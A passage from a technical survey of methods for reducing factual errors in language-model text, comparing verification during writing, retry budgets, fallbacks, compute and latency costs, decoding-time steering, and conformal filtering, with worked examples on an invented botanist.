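Kang and colleagues also paired EVER's corrected biographies with uncorrected ones to train Llama 2 7B to prefer the corrected versions. When the corrections came from the model's own memory, training raised precision from 36.8% to 47.3%, about as much as making such corrections during writing. Training on corrections based on search raised it to 52.8%, far below the 76.9% that the same model reached with live searches. Apparently, training can make the model's writing somewhat more cautious but can't supply the facts that a search would find about a new person.

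### Checking during writing or afterwards

EVER's results allow some comparison with methods that check a finished answer, the approach that the snowballing argument is meant to rule out. One such method, Chain-of-Verification, writes a complete draft, plans questions about its facts, answers them separately and then writes a corrected version. With Llama 65B, an early Meta model, factual precision was 55.9% for ordinary answers, 71.4% with Chain-of-Verification and 72.9% with EVER. Neither method used a search. Checking a finished draft therefore raised precision by 15.5 points, compared with 17 for EVER. Kang and colleagues took the Chain-of-Verification score from another paper, so differences in prompts or settings could explain the 1.5-point gap.

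EVER should have a larger advantage in reasoning tasks, because later steps depend on earlier ones. On 500 questions that each require several facts, EVER with search gave the exact answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 40.3% for CRITIC, which corrects the whole chain of reasoning at the end. With 500 questions, a difference of that size could be due to chance, and CRITIC's score comes from a different paper.

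A third comparison looks much better for checking early. It involves a system, listed in the table as "search after writing", that finds evidence for a finished answer and edits whatever the evidence doesn't support. The figures are factual precision on biographies:

| Method | Llama 2 7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36.8% | 71.8% |
| EVER, checking from memory | 46.7% | 75.2% |
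| Search after writing | 37.8% | 74.3% |
| EVER, checking by search | 76.9% | 94.5% |
| Search before writing, no checks | 79.4% | 92.7% |
| Search before writing, then EVER with search | 86.4% | 95.8% |

With Llama 2 7B, EVER scores 39 points higher than the editing system that searches after the text is written. Timing is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the editing system is designed to preserve the original text, while EVER rewrites any sentence it can't confirm. The editing system also failed to reduce errors about less famous people, while EVER's precision stayed fairly steady for them.

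The evidence made more difference than the timing. Llama 2 7B gained about 10 points from checks against memory and 40 from checks against search results. Giving it search results before it wrote, without any checks, worked slightly better than either. Adding EVER to those search results gained another 7 points for Llama 2 7B and 3 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose share of unsupported claims fell from 7.3% to 4.2%.

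A fairer test of timing would run EVER's questions, searches and rewrites once during writing and once on the finished text. Existing comparisons suggest that the difference would be small for biographies, which agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding that a false opening barely affects the rest. *The Hallucination Snowball* found a much larger benefit from early checks, but in a chain of agents that reworked one another's claims.

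### Using the rejected draft as a search query

A rejected draft can help find evidence because it shows what the model was about to discuss. *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes a system called FLARE that uses drafts this way. The model first drafts the next sentence without retrieved documents. If every token in the draft has a probability above a threshold, FLARE keeps the sentence. Otherwise it searches for documents related to the draft, adds them to the prompt, has the model write the sentence again and accepts the new version without checking it.

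Searching for a false sentence can return the wrong pages. In the paper's example, the model writes that Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania, when he attended the University of Delaware, and a search for that sentence may return pages about the wrong university. FLARE therefore removes the least probable words from the query, or has another model write a question about them, such as which university Biden attended. On questions that combine two facts, removing these words raised the share of exactly correct answers from 48.8% to 51.0%. In two other tests, writing questions worked about as well as removing words.

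The choice of query mattered more than this cleaning. Searching with the draft of the next sentence gave 48.8% correct answers, while searching with the previous sentence gave 39.0%, about the same as searching only once, before writing (39.4%). These tests used GPT-3.5 and at most 500 examples from each dataset.

FLARE's advantage over a single search was smaller where answers were more open-ended. On ambiguous questions that need a long answer, FLARE scored 41.3% and a single search scored 40.0%. Jiang and colleagues found no significant gain on two other datasets, one of short conversational replies and one of long explanations.

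More searching can lower accuracy. On yes/no questions that require common sense, the model was right 72.9% of the time with no search and 68.6% with a single search at the start. FLARE reached 77.3%, but its accuracy fell when it searched for more than about half of the sentences. Irrelevant documents can evidently distract a model from what it already knows. *Evolve* (2026) takes the opposite approach with small models, collecting all the material before writing begins.

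Token probability is a weak detector, so FLARE will miss many errors that the model states confidently. The search in its second step doesn't depend on that detector, so a system with a better probe could run the same kind of search for rejected sentences.

### How many retries to allow

If each draft passes independently with probability Z, the chance that all N drafts fail is

P(all fail) = (1 − Z)^N

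For the familiar and obscure subjects in the earlier worked cases, Z was 0.56 and 0.26. With three drafts, the system fails to produce an accepted segment 9% of the time on the familiar subject and 41% of the time on the obscure one. To keep the chance of failure below a chosen level δ, the budget must satisfy

N ≥ ln δ ÷ ln(1 − Z)

A 5% limit requires 4 drafts on the familiar subject and 10 on the obscure one. A 1% limit requires 6 and 16.

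Even a small chance of failure per sentence adds up over a long answer. With three drafts per sentence, a ten-sentence answer on the familiar subject has a 59% chance of needing the fallback at least once, so designers can't treat the fallback as a rare exception.

The formula alone gives no reason to stop, because under its assumptions the next draft always has the same chance of passing. The reason comes from not knowing Z. Each failure makes it more likely that the subject is one the model knows little about, and on such subjects a draft that passes is less trustworthy. Suppose the two subjects are equally likely at the start:

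| Drafts that have failed | Chance that the subject is the obscure one | Chance that the next draft passes | Chance that it is false if it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 41% | 32% |
| 1 | 63% | 37% | 38% |
| 3 | 83% | 31% | 52% |
| 5 | 93% | 28% | 62% |

After three failures, a draft that passes is more likely to be false than true. A fixed limit on retries is a crude response to this. A system could instead make its threshold stricter after each failure, or require evidence from a search before accepting a late draft.

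In the retry experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, retries succeeded far less often than the formula predicts. The rescue rate over five retries was 25% to 36%. If every retry had an equal chance, that would correspond to a pass rate of only 6% to 9% per retry, compared with 58% at the first attempt. Developers who choose the number of retries from the first-draft pass rate will therefore expect far too many rescues. They would do better to measure how often the second, third and fourth drafts pass, and to have people check how many of the passing drafts are true.

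Actual budgets range widely:

| System | Attempts allowed | When they run out |
|---|---|---|
| FLARE | One redraft with search results | Keeps the redraft unchecked |
| EVER | Usually one round of correction | Warns, or declines to answer |
| ChatProtect | Three rounds of revision | Deletes the sentence |
| CuratorKIT | Five model calls per rejected sample | Discards the sample and logs the reason |
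| STARS | 20 drafts per block | Keeps the block anyway |
| REVERSE | 10 retries before going further back, 50 per answer | Keeps the text with a warning |

The numbers aren't directly comparable, since a retry in REVERSE may be only a few words long, while a correction in EVER involves several questions and perhaps a web search. CuratorKIT can also discard samples because nobody is waiting for a particular one, whereas a user who has asked about Marwick's career expects an answer.

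### When the retries run out

Leaving the segment out keeps a doubtful claim from the reader and out of the later text. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) applies this idea to models that reason before answering, estimating how reliable each reasoning step is and putting only the reliable content into the final answer. Omission works well for details the user didn't ask about, such as the name of Marwick's school. It works poorly if the user asked where she went to school and the answer skips the question without saying so.

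A more general statement can sometimes preserve part of the information. If the model gives Marwick's year of birth as 1931, 1934 and 1938 in different samples, they all agree on the 1930s. A broader claim is at least as likely to be true as a narrower one that implies it. ChatProtect did something similar when it removed William T. Freeman's disputed date of birth and kept the country. However, generalising can fill an answer with safe but empty statements, such as that Marwick "worked in Britain". It also doesn't help if every sample falls in the wrong decade.

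Adding a warning keeps the detail in the text and lets the reader judge it. Kang and colleagues had people examine 300 cases that EVER had labelled "not enough information". In 65%, the evidence didn't mention the point. In 15%, it was relevant but required a further inference, and 9% were matters of opinion. The remaining 11% were labelled wrongly, because the evidence did settle the question. This label therefore usually means only that the search found nothing about the point. Unless the system hides the flagged sentence from the model, later sentences can build on it.

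Searching is the only fallback that can supply a fact the model never learned. Retrieved evidence improved EVER's results considerably, so a system with access to search should probably use it after the first or second rejection, before retrying many times from the model's memory. The system still needs another fallback for claims that no source covers.

Stopping makes sense after repeated failures, which suggest that the model can add little more on the subject. SHARS continues drafting after each rejected sentence but ends the answer after a set number of consecutive failures. For short questions, stopping means declining to answer, and attempting a correction first can make this less frequent. With retrieved documents and an instruction to say when it didn't know, GPT-3.5 Turbo declined 14.7% of trivia questions and answered 79.2% of the rest correctly. With EVER, it declined 5.3% and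 answered 82.3% of the rest correctly.

A system can also give the user a reason for stopping. On questions with a false premise or too little information, REVERSE often rejected everything and returned a blank answer. Wu and colleagues then prompted the model again, instructing it to point out the false premise or say what was missing. On HaloQuest, a set of difficult questions about images, this helped raise LLaVA-v1.5's accuracy from 17.1% to 31.8% on false premises and from 10.7% to 26.9% on questions with too little information. But accuracy fell from 39.5% to 31.5% on answerable but visually difficult questions, because the system also held back answers that would have been right.

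## The cost in time and computing

Each retry means writing another draft and usually checking it as well. If a draft costs d to write and c to check, and passes with probability Z, then the average cost of an accepted segment is

cost = (d + c) ÷ Z

The formula assumes that every draft has the same chance of passing and that the system keeps trying until one does. In the earlier worked cases, an accepted sentence took 1.8 drafts on the familiar subject and 3.8 on the obscure one, with one check per draft.

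### When checking costs more than writing

Suppose a sentence contains three claims, and a detector like HalluSE generates two questions about each claim and samples five answers to each question. That makes 30 short answers per draft, or about 54 per accepted sentence on the familiar subject. If the sentence has 25 tokens and each answer has 10, the model writes 300 tokens to check 25. This count excludes splitting the sentence into claims, writing the questions and comparing the meanings of the answers.

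A probe adds almost no computation, because it reads activations that the model already computed while writing the draft. Asking the model whether its own draft is true adds an intermediate amount. *Score × Decoder* (2026) describes a version that needs one extra run of the model per candidate, which roughly doubles the computation compared with scoring the candidate by its probability.

The table gives the work needed to produce an accepted sentence as a multiple of the work needed to write it once. It assumes that all three detectors have the same error rates.

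| Detector | Familiar subject | Obscure subject |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| Asking the model whether the draft is true | 3.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 sampled answers | 23 | 50 |

Sampling would have to be much more accurate than a probe to justify the extra time and computing, but in the tests by Obeso and colleagues, the probe was more accurate.

A strict threshold is also hard to use when each check takes a lot of computing. The strict detector described earlier needed 12.5 drafts per accepted segment on the obscure subject. To get a 25-token sentence at that rate, the model writes about 310 tokens with a probe and more than 4,000 with a check that samples 30 answers per draft.

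One reason for SHARS to rewrite partly false sentences is that throwing a sentence away wastes all the answers used to check it, although rewriting takes an extra call to the model. In the tests by Li and colleagues, SHARS took 1.6 times as long without rewriting. It also answered far fewer prompts, so if the running times are averages over all prompts, it took 2.7 times as long for each answer a user received.

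### Measured running times

Chang and colleagues timed Monitoring Decoding, which checks a small model's output against a large model every few tokens. Llama 2 7B answered trivia questions one at a time on a single Nvidia A100 chip, and Llama 2 70B checked its output. The competing methods that compare whole answers sampled eight answers for each question.

| Method | Milliseconds per token | Compared with greedy decoding |
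|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 19.9 | 1.0 |
| Monitoring Decoding | 113.8 | 5.7 |
| Self-refinement | 182.6 | 9.2 |
| Integrative Decoding | 183.1 | 9.2 |
| Choosing the most consistent answer | 245.8 | 12.3 |
| Merging what the answers have in common | 316.7 | 15.9 |

One of the reported figures for Monitoring Decoding must be wrong. Its reported latency of 113.8 milliseconds per token is equivalent to 8.8 tokens per second, but its reported speed is 19.0. The two measurements agree for the other methods. If the speed is correct, Monitoring Decoding takes about 2.7 times as long as greedy decoding, not 5.7 times. It is faster than the whole-answer methods in either case.

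Like the accuracy tests, the timings do not include the large model running on its own. At the usual two bytes per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model needs 140 gigabytes of memory, and the chip in this test has 80. The researchers presumably compressed the checker or kept part of it in slower memory, and either choice would affect the running time.

According to the Paper Notes summary of the work by Li and colleagues, SHARS uses roughly 10 to 50 times as much computing as greedy decoding, and a half to a third as much as Self-Endorse needs for the same precision. The first range is plausible, since the made-up example above came out at 23 and 50. A wide range is also to be expected, because the amount of computing depends on the subject, the threshold and the number of claims in a sentence. Both figures should still be treated as rough until someone has checked them against the paper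 itself.

### How long the user waits

Total computing determines what a company pays, but it can be a poor guide to how long a user waits. To write one token, the chip has to read all the model's weights from memory. One reading can serve many texts at once, so writing eight answers in parallel takes little longer than writing one. The whole-answer methods in the table would therefore have done much better if the test had let them sample their answers this way. Parallel sampling saves time when a chip would otherwise be underused, but a busy service already fills its chips with other users' requests, so thirty extra answers take up capacity that could have served thirty users.

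Chatbots usually hide their slowness by streaming, which means showing each token as soon as the model has written it. A rejection loop has to hold back each segment until it passes, so the text arrives a sentence at a time. Otherwise, the user might read that Marwick was an architect before the system deletes the sentence, or a voice assistant might speak it, or another program might act on it, and deleting the sentence wouldn't undo any of these.

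How long that takes depends mostly on how much of the check can run in parallel. Suppose the model writes 50 tokens per second and the sentence again has 25 tokens. The check has three stages, each of which needs the result of the one before:

| Stage | One after another | In parallel where possible |
|---|---|---|
| Write the draft (25 tokens) | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Split it into claims (30 tokens) | 0.6 s | 0.6 s |
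| Write six questions (15 tokens each) | 1.8 s | 0.6 s |
| Write 30 answers (10 tokens each) | 6.0 s | 0.2 s |
| Total per draft | 8.9 s | 1.9 s |
| Average per accepted sentence, familiar subject | 15.9 s | 3.4 s |

The parallel version writes the questions for the three claims at the same time, and then all 30 answers at once. Someone who reads 240 words a minute needs nearly five seconds for a sentence of this length. On the familiar subject, the text would therefore arrive faster than most people read it, apart from the wait for the first sentence and occasional delays when several drafts fail in a row. If the first three drafts fail, the sentence takes at least 7.6 seconds. On the obscure subject, a sentence takes 7.3 seconds on average.

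The system can shorten the wait further by writing several drafts at once and keeping the first in line that passes. (Keeping the one with the highest score instead would turn the method into a small best-of-N.) With four drafts at a time, the figures are:

| | Familiar subject | Obscure subject |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait, one draft at a time | 3.4 s | 7.3 s |
| Average wait, four at a time | 2.0 s | 2.7 s |
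| Extra drafting and checking | 133% | 49% |

Parallel drafts waste less computing on the obscure subject, because the system would probably have needed most of them anyway. A system could start with one draft and switch to four after the first failure. SHARS can't easily do this with its Following strategy, because the model writes each new draft after reading the rejected one.

A system can also start on the next sentence while it checks the current one. That work is lost if the current sentence fails, which happens 44% of the time on the familiar subject. Starting early saves at most the half-second it takes to write a draft, so it helps very little when the check is slow.

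### Avoiding repeated work

A detector repeats much of its computation. A language model stores intermediate results for every token it has processed, and software can reuse them for any text that begins the same way. After a rejection, the system keeps the stored results for the accepted text and discards only those for the deleted draft. Five answers to the same question can also share the stored results for that question. Reuse saves the most computation for checks with long prompts, such as ChatProtect's, which repeat the text before each sentence.

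*Decoding Memories* (2025) extends the reuse to the answers themselves. If five sampled answers all begin "Edda Marwick was born in the year" and then differ, the model has computed the same opening five times, and the method skips the repeated runs. If each answer is ten tokens long and the first seven are identical, five answers would need 22 runs of the model instead of 50. The method also lowers the temperature as the answer goes on, which makes the words around the fact more likely to match from one sample to the next. This could also make the fact itself more repeatable, in which case a guess would look more like knowledge.

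Another way to save computation is to run the answer-sampling detector only on sentences that need it. Suppose a probe scores every draft first, and the system accepts the safest half, rejects the worst fifth and sends the remaining 30% to the detector. The average falls from 30 short answers per draft to 9. However, the detector then doesn't check false sentences that the probe scores as safe. For example, entity probes tend to miss a false link between two real names, which would go straight into the answer.

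If the system rejects whole sentences, it can also stop checking at the first claim that fails. With three claims that each pass 80% of the time, it checks 2.4 on average. SHARS can't stop early because it needs the result for every claim before it can rewrite the sentence. Stopping early also requires checking claims one by one, which loses the time saved by checking them in parallel.

### Steering the model instead of rejecting its text

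DESCAPE avoids separate checks altogether by adjusting the score of each candidate token before the software picks one. Ryu and colleagues looked for the layers a model relies on most for facts by switching off one component in several neighbouring layers at a time. In Llama 3.1 8B these turned out to be layers 12 to 18. Their signal for a candidate token is

δ = ln(probability from the complete model ÷ probability with those layers' component switched off)

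A token with δ between 0.5 and 3 gets a bonus of 0.3, since factual words usually have a raised signal. A token with δ above 3, where false tokens are more common, gets a penalty of half the excess over 3. The system adds this adjustment to the logarithm of the token's probability.

Suppose the full model gives "architect" a probability of 0.5 and "botanist" 0.3, and switching off the component lowers these to 0.01 and 0.05. The signals are then 3.9 for "architect" and 1.8 for "botanist". After the adjustment, "architect" scores −1.15 and "botanist" −0.90, so "botanist", the true word, now ranks first.

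Computing δ directly means running the model twice for every token, which took 53.6 milliseconds compared with 25.0 for greedy decoding. Ryu and colleagues therefore trained a small network to estimate δ from a single run, which cut the time to 27.5 milliseconds, or 1.10 times greedy decoding. This speed depends on a rule that ends the search early. In a smaller test, decoding took twice as long without the rule. The user waits only slightly longer than with greedy decoding, but the chip does several times as much arithmetic because DESCAPE keeps five unfinished versions of the answer going at once.

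The benefit is uncertain. On FActScore's biographies, DESCAPE raised Llama 3.1's score from 47.1 to 67.2. That gain is as large as the one reported for SHARS, and DESCAPE adds only a small fraction of the delay. But a Mistral model improved only from 47.0 to 47.9, and a Qwen model from 40.7 to 40.8. In a trial on 100 examples with Llama 3.1, the same search scored 57.8 with the signal turned off and 61.6 with it on, so most of the 20-point gain may not come from the signal.

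Speculative decoding already runs a small model alongside a large one, so it is another place to put a check. Chen, Wang and Hu (2026), in *SFAD*, trained the small model on about 36,000 examples to follow a supplied document closely. At each token, the system multiplies the disagreement between the two models by the small model's certainty. If the product is below a threshold of about 0.5, ordinary speculative decoding continues. If it is higher, the system raises the large model's scores for the tokens that the small model rates highly. For example, a disagreement of 0.55 and a certainty of 0.3 give 0.17, which changes nothing, while 0.89 and 0.97 give 0.86, and the small model's choice is probably selected.

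With Qwen3-14B as the large model, Chen and colleagues report that SFAD took 0.78 to 0.85 times as long as ordinary decoding. Contrastive methods, which run the model with and without the document and compare the results, took 2.0 to 2.45 times as long. On one set of long answers, SFAD raised the score for faithfulness to the document from 59.7 to 90.9. Llama 3.1 70B scored 92.5 but took 5.3 times as long as Qwen3-14B.

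The speedup is uncertain because Chen and colleagues report two very different figures. They measured a speedup of 2.48 times on 200 examples, but they also report running times of 0.78 to 0.85 of the original, a speedup of only 1.2 to 1.3 times. The test sets differ, but that hardly explains a twofold gap.

SFAD helps only when there is a document to follow. If a 14-billion-parameter model writes a biography from memory, a 1.7-billion-parameter model would be a poor check on its output. Neither DESCAPE nor SFAD evaluates finished claims, so neither can omit a sentence or end an answer when the model lacks enough information.

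### Training with the detector's signal

Training a model to write fewer false sentences reduces the number of retries, and a developer has to do the training only once. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to train Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. One probe finds phrases that make a checkable claim, and a second estimates whether each phrase is false. When the second probe flags a phrase, the model reviews it separately and keeps, retracts or corrects it. Two further probes score the retraction or correction, and the training rewards the model for high scores.

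The labels for these probes came from Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. Prasad and colleagues estimate that grading a correction during training costs about one ninetieth as much with the probes as with Gemini.

The reward comes from probes that read the activations of the original, untrained model, so the model in training can't raise its score by changing its own activations. It could still learn to write text that the probes overrate.

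The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. For each flagged phrase it wrote 32 possible corrections and kept the one the probes scored highest, which is a large amount of extra writing. The 58 points break down as follows:

| Source of the reduction | Points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer errors to begin with | 10 |
| Corrections placed in the answer improve the text that follows | 35 |
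| Corrections fix the flagged phrases themselves | 13 |

Only the training in the first row would reduce the time and computing a rejection loop needs, and not by much. If training cut false drafts by a tenth on both subjects in the worked cases, the loop would need 4% fewer drafts on the familiar one and 17% fewer on the obscure one. The result in the second row is more relevant to when to check, because it suggests that acting on an error while the model is still writing improves the rest of the answer. However, the improvement may come from the model seeing the correction and becoming more careful, which wouldn't happen if the error were silently deleted.

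### Falling prices

An overhead of 10 to 50 times would once have ruled out most uses, but computing for AI is getting cheaper very quickly. In *The plunging price of thought*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, which compounds to a factor of 13 over a year. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) give the example of a 75% score on a test of PhD-level science, whose cost fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months.

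If prices fall 13-fold a year, they offset a 10-fold overhead in about 11 months and a 50-fold overhead in about 18. A developer who was willing to pay for plain answers in mid-2025 could therefore run the most expensive version of the loop on a model of the same quality for about the same money at the end of 2026. At an assumed price of $2 per million tokens, a 500-token biography costs 0.1 cents, or 2.3 cents with a 23-fold overhead. That is negligible for a medical summary that a doctor would otherwise have to check line by line, but not for a free chatbot with a billion users.

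The trend may make the loop look somewhat better than it is. Roodman's five benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games of skill, where small models have improved enormously. Remembering obscure facts seems to depend more on a model's size, so the price of an accurate biography may be falling more slowly. Plain answers also get cheaper at the same rate, so the loop still costs the same multiple of a plain answer, and the money for 23 sentences' worth of writing could go towards a larger model or a web search instead. Lower prices do not by themselves shorten the wait, because the model still has to finish a draft before the detector can check it.

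## The cost in information

A fallible detector removes true statements along with false ones, and cheaper computing doesn't change that. Factual precision doesn't measure this loss. A system can raise its precision by making fewer or vaguer claims or by declining to answer, all of which leave the reader knowing less. Readers lose the most information on obscure subjects, where the detector rejects most of what the model writes.

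### Two biographies

Suppose one system writes this about the invented botanist:

> Edda Marwick was a Scottish botanist. She died in 2004.

Another system writes this:

> Edda Marwick was a Scottish botanist, born in Leith in 1931. She studied in Edinburgh and taught at the University of Glasgow. She specialised in mosses, collected them in Norway and wrote a field guide. She won a national medal, retired to Fife and died in 2004.

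The short biography contains three claims, all true. The long one contains twelve, of which two are false, because it misstates where she taught and credits her with a medal she never won. The short biography therefore has higher precision (100% versus 83%), although the long one gives the reader far more information.

Judging answers by precision generally favours short ones. Adding a claim raises an answer's expected precision only if the new claim is more likely to be true than the average claim already there. A system built only to maximise precision would therefore write only the claim it was most confident in.

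Counting supported claims per answer shows the difference, since the short biography has 3 and the long one has 10. FActScore leaves refusals out of its average, but the response rate, the share of prompts that receive an answer, shows them. A system that answers 60 of 100 prompts with ten true claims each provides 600 true claims, while one that answers all 100 with eight each provides 800.

Wei and colleagues, who built LongFact in 2024, combined precision and quantity in a single score, F1@K. Ordinary recall would need a list of every fact an ideal answer should contain. As *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) explains, nobody can usually write such a list, so Wei and colleagues chose a number K of supported claims that a reader wants. For an answer with S supported and N unsupported claims,

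precision P = S ÷ (S + N)

recall R = S ÷ K, or 1 if S is larger than K

F1@K = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R)

and the score is 0 if S is 0. For the long biography with K = 10, P is 0.83 and R is 1, so F1@10 is 0.91.

| Claims wanted (K) | Short biography | Long biography |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| 30 | 0.18 | 0.48 |

The short biography scores higher only if the reader wants no more than three facts, so the choice of K matters. *VERISCORE* (2024) sets K to the median number of claims that the tested models make on a given kind of prompt. An answer's score can therefore fall just because the other tested models make more claims.

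F1@K also counts every true claim equally, however trivial. *Beyond Precision* (2026) instead lists relevant facts from retrieved documents and measures how many of them the answer covers. A biography that described Leith at length and never mentioned botany could score well on F1@K but would score poorly on this measure.

### When a claim is worth the risk

F1@K has no setting for how much harm a false claim does, though a wrong detail matters more in a medical summary than in a pub quiz. Suppose a true claim is worth 1 to the reader, a false one costs c, and leaving the claim out is worth 0. If the claim is true with probability p, its expected value is

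p − c × (1 − p)

which is positive only when

p > c ÷ (1 + c)

If c is 4, a claim should stay only if it is more than 80% likely to be true. The short biography is then worth 3 and the long one 10 − 2 × 4 = 2, so the short one is better. The long one is better when c is below 3.5.

A system that can judge claims one by one has better options than either biography. Suppose three of the twelve claims have a 98% chance of being true, five have a 90% chance and four have a 65% chance, which gives about ten true claims on average. The expected values are:

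| Cost of a false claim | Required probability | Keep all twelve | Keep the likeliest eight | Keep the safest three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 8.1 | 6.9 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 2.2 | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 0.95 | −29.2 | −3.8 | 1.7 |

The same rule explains why the system says less about obscure subjects. In the earlier worked cases, 86% of accepted segments were true on the familiar subject and 31% on the obscure one. At c = 4, the system should keep the segments it accepts on the familiar subject and say nothing about the obscure one.

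The rule needs a real probability, and a detector's raw score may not be one. If only 70% of the claims that a detector scores at 0.9 are true, a cutoff of 0.8 accepts those claims even though they do more harm than good. The rule also treats claims as separate. Later sentences may build on a false profession at the start of a biography, so it does more harm than a false date at the end.

Most tests of language models in effect set c to 0. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech found that nine of the ten popular tests they examined mark answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The required probability is then 0, so a model does best by always guessing. Factual precision, by contrast, rewards a model for saying less. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist partly because developers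 optimise models for tests that reward guessing.

They propose stating a confidence target t in the question itself and deducting t ÷ (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. This is the same rule solved for the penalty, so a target of 80% gives a penalty of 4. They want the target stated because, when the penalty is hidden, a bold model can score higher under one penalty and a cautious model under another. With a stated target, a single model could score best at every setting by adjusting how much it says.

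Kalai and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect errors on obscure facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training. No pattern predicts a person's birthday, so if the training data barely mentions it, the model can only guess or decline to answer.

### Correct answers lost to a detector

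Obeso and colleagues measured the trade-off on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Their system monitored a probe's score at every token. When a score passed a threshold, the system stopped the model and replied that it didn't know. With a lower threshold, the system attempted fewer questions but answered a larger share of them correctly. The table compares no monitoring with a threshold of 0.5, and its last two columns are calculated by multiplying the other two.

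| Model | Questions attempted | Accuracy when attempted | Correct per 100 questions | Wrong per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.1% → 19.1% | 27.9% → 50.4% | 21.2 → 9.6 | 54.9 → 9.5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 29.5% → 7.6% | 18.6% → 37.6% | 5.5 → 2.9 | 24.0 → 4.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 59.8% → 9.2% | 9.1% → 23.2% | 5.4 → 2.1 | 54.4 → 7.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.1% → 2.2% | 19.7% → 48.8% | 2.0 → 1.1 | 8.1 → 1.1 |
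| Qwen 2.5 7B | 79.4% → 11.2% | 5.5% → 11.3% | 4.4 → 1.3 | 75.0 → 9.9 |

The probe removed at least 80% of the wrong answers from every model, but also between 46% and 71% of the correct ones. For Llama 3.3 70B, this is a net gain if a wrong answer does more than about a quarter as much harm as a correct one does good. If it does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the monitored model is still worse than giving no answers, because barely half of its remaining answers are right. Obeso and colleagues consider the loss of correct answers too large for practical use. However, SimpleQA is an unusually hard test, with questions chosen to be difficult for GPT-4, and a model that knew more of the answers would start with a higher share of correct ones.

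Deleting claims from long answers also removes true information along with false. When Bouchard and colleagues raised precision from 72% to about 90% by removing the less certain half of the claims, they deleted about 23 false claims and 27 true ones out of every 100. By the decision rule, this deletion is worthwhile only if the harm of a false claim is more than about 1.2 times the value of a true one.

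### Deleting claims to meet a stated error rate

In these experiments the researchers chose a threshold and then saw what error rate resulted. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) work in the other direction in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*. The user names an acceptable error rate α, and the method finds a threshold that meets it:

1. A model answers a set of n calibration questions, and software splits the answers into claims and scores each claim for confidence.
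2. People label every claim as true or false.
3. For each answer, the software finds the cutoff above which no false claim remains.
4. It sorts the n cutoffs from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.
5. For a new question, it deletes every claim that scores below this cutoff and joins the rest into a text.

Suppose α is 0.2 and the cutoffs for nine calibration answers are 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.55, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90. The position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the cutoff is 0.70. A new answer has its own unknown cutoff, which is equally likely to fall in any of the ten places in the order. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case 0.70 is strict enough. The guarantee is

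P(every remaining claim is true) ≥ 1 − α

This is a stricter standard than precision, because one false claim makes the whole answer count as wrong.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, scoring each claim by how many of five other answers contained it. No more than 30% of the original biographies were free of false claims, and to meet a target of 80%, they had to remove about half of the claims. On questions from Google searches, removing about a quarter of the claims raised the share of fully correct answers by 15 points. On mathematics problems, removing a tenth of the steps produced the same gain.

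Filtering can leave little information in a text. GPT-4's biography of Zamfir Ralli-Arbore covered his party, his campaigns and his work as a historian. The filtered version gave his years of birth and death and described him as a Romanian political activist from Bessarabia.

The guarantee assumes that the calibration questions and the new ones are exchangeable, meaning they come from the same source and could have arrived in any order. It also holds only on average. If nine in ten questions are about famous people and 99% of those answers are fully correct, the overall rate is still 90% when only 9% of the answers about obscure people are fully correct.

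Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the exchangeability assumption in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* When they calibrated on claims by GPT-4 and filtered claims by the small model Qwen3-4B, the share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, especially when the target was high. Replacing some true claims with plausible false ones lowered that share sharply. Adding similar false claims to the calibration set brought the share back to the target but left many more answers empty. A rejection loop calibrated on ordinary answers would have the same problem, because redrafting changes the text.

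An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as correct under the guarantee. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) tested GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, and Llama 3.1 8B with a search tool. On one set of questions, 65% of GPT-6 Luna's answers were fully supported before filtering. With a target of 95%, the share counted as correct rose to about 98%, but 83% of the answers were empty and only about 15% had some content and no unsupported claims. The filter had removed nearly all the answers with unsupported claims, along with about three-quarters of the fully supported ones.

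Across both models and three sets of questions, between 17% and 60% of answers kept any content at the 95% target, and between 11% and 43% of claims survived. The small calibration sets probably made the filter stricter, because with 30 calibration answers, a 95% target puts the cutoff at the highest score that any false claim reached. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found even heavier losses. Raising its target from 90% to 95% reduced the share of claims that survived from between 20% and 60% to between 4% and 31%.

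### Making a claim vaguer instead of deleting it

A model that can't reliably give someone's exact date of birth may still get the year right. In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025), the system samples 100 answers to a question, groups them by meaning and starts from the most common group. It then adds the most similar groups until they cover a chosen share of the samples, and GPT-4o writes a statement broad enough to include them all. In one example, the answer for the performer Pepi Litman's birthplace widened from "Kiev" to a cultural centre in central or eastern Ukraine, and then to one anywhere in Ukraine. A calibration set determines how large the share must be to reach a given accuracy.

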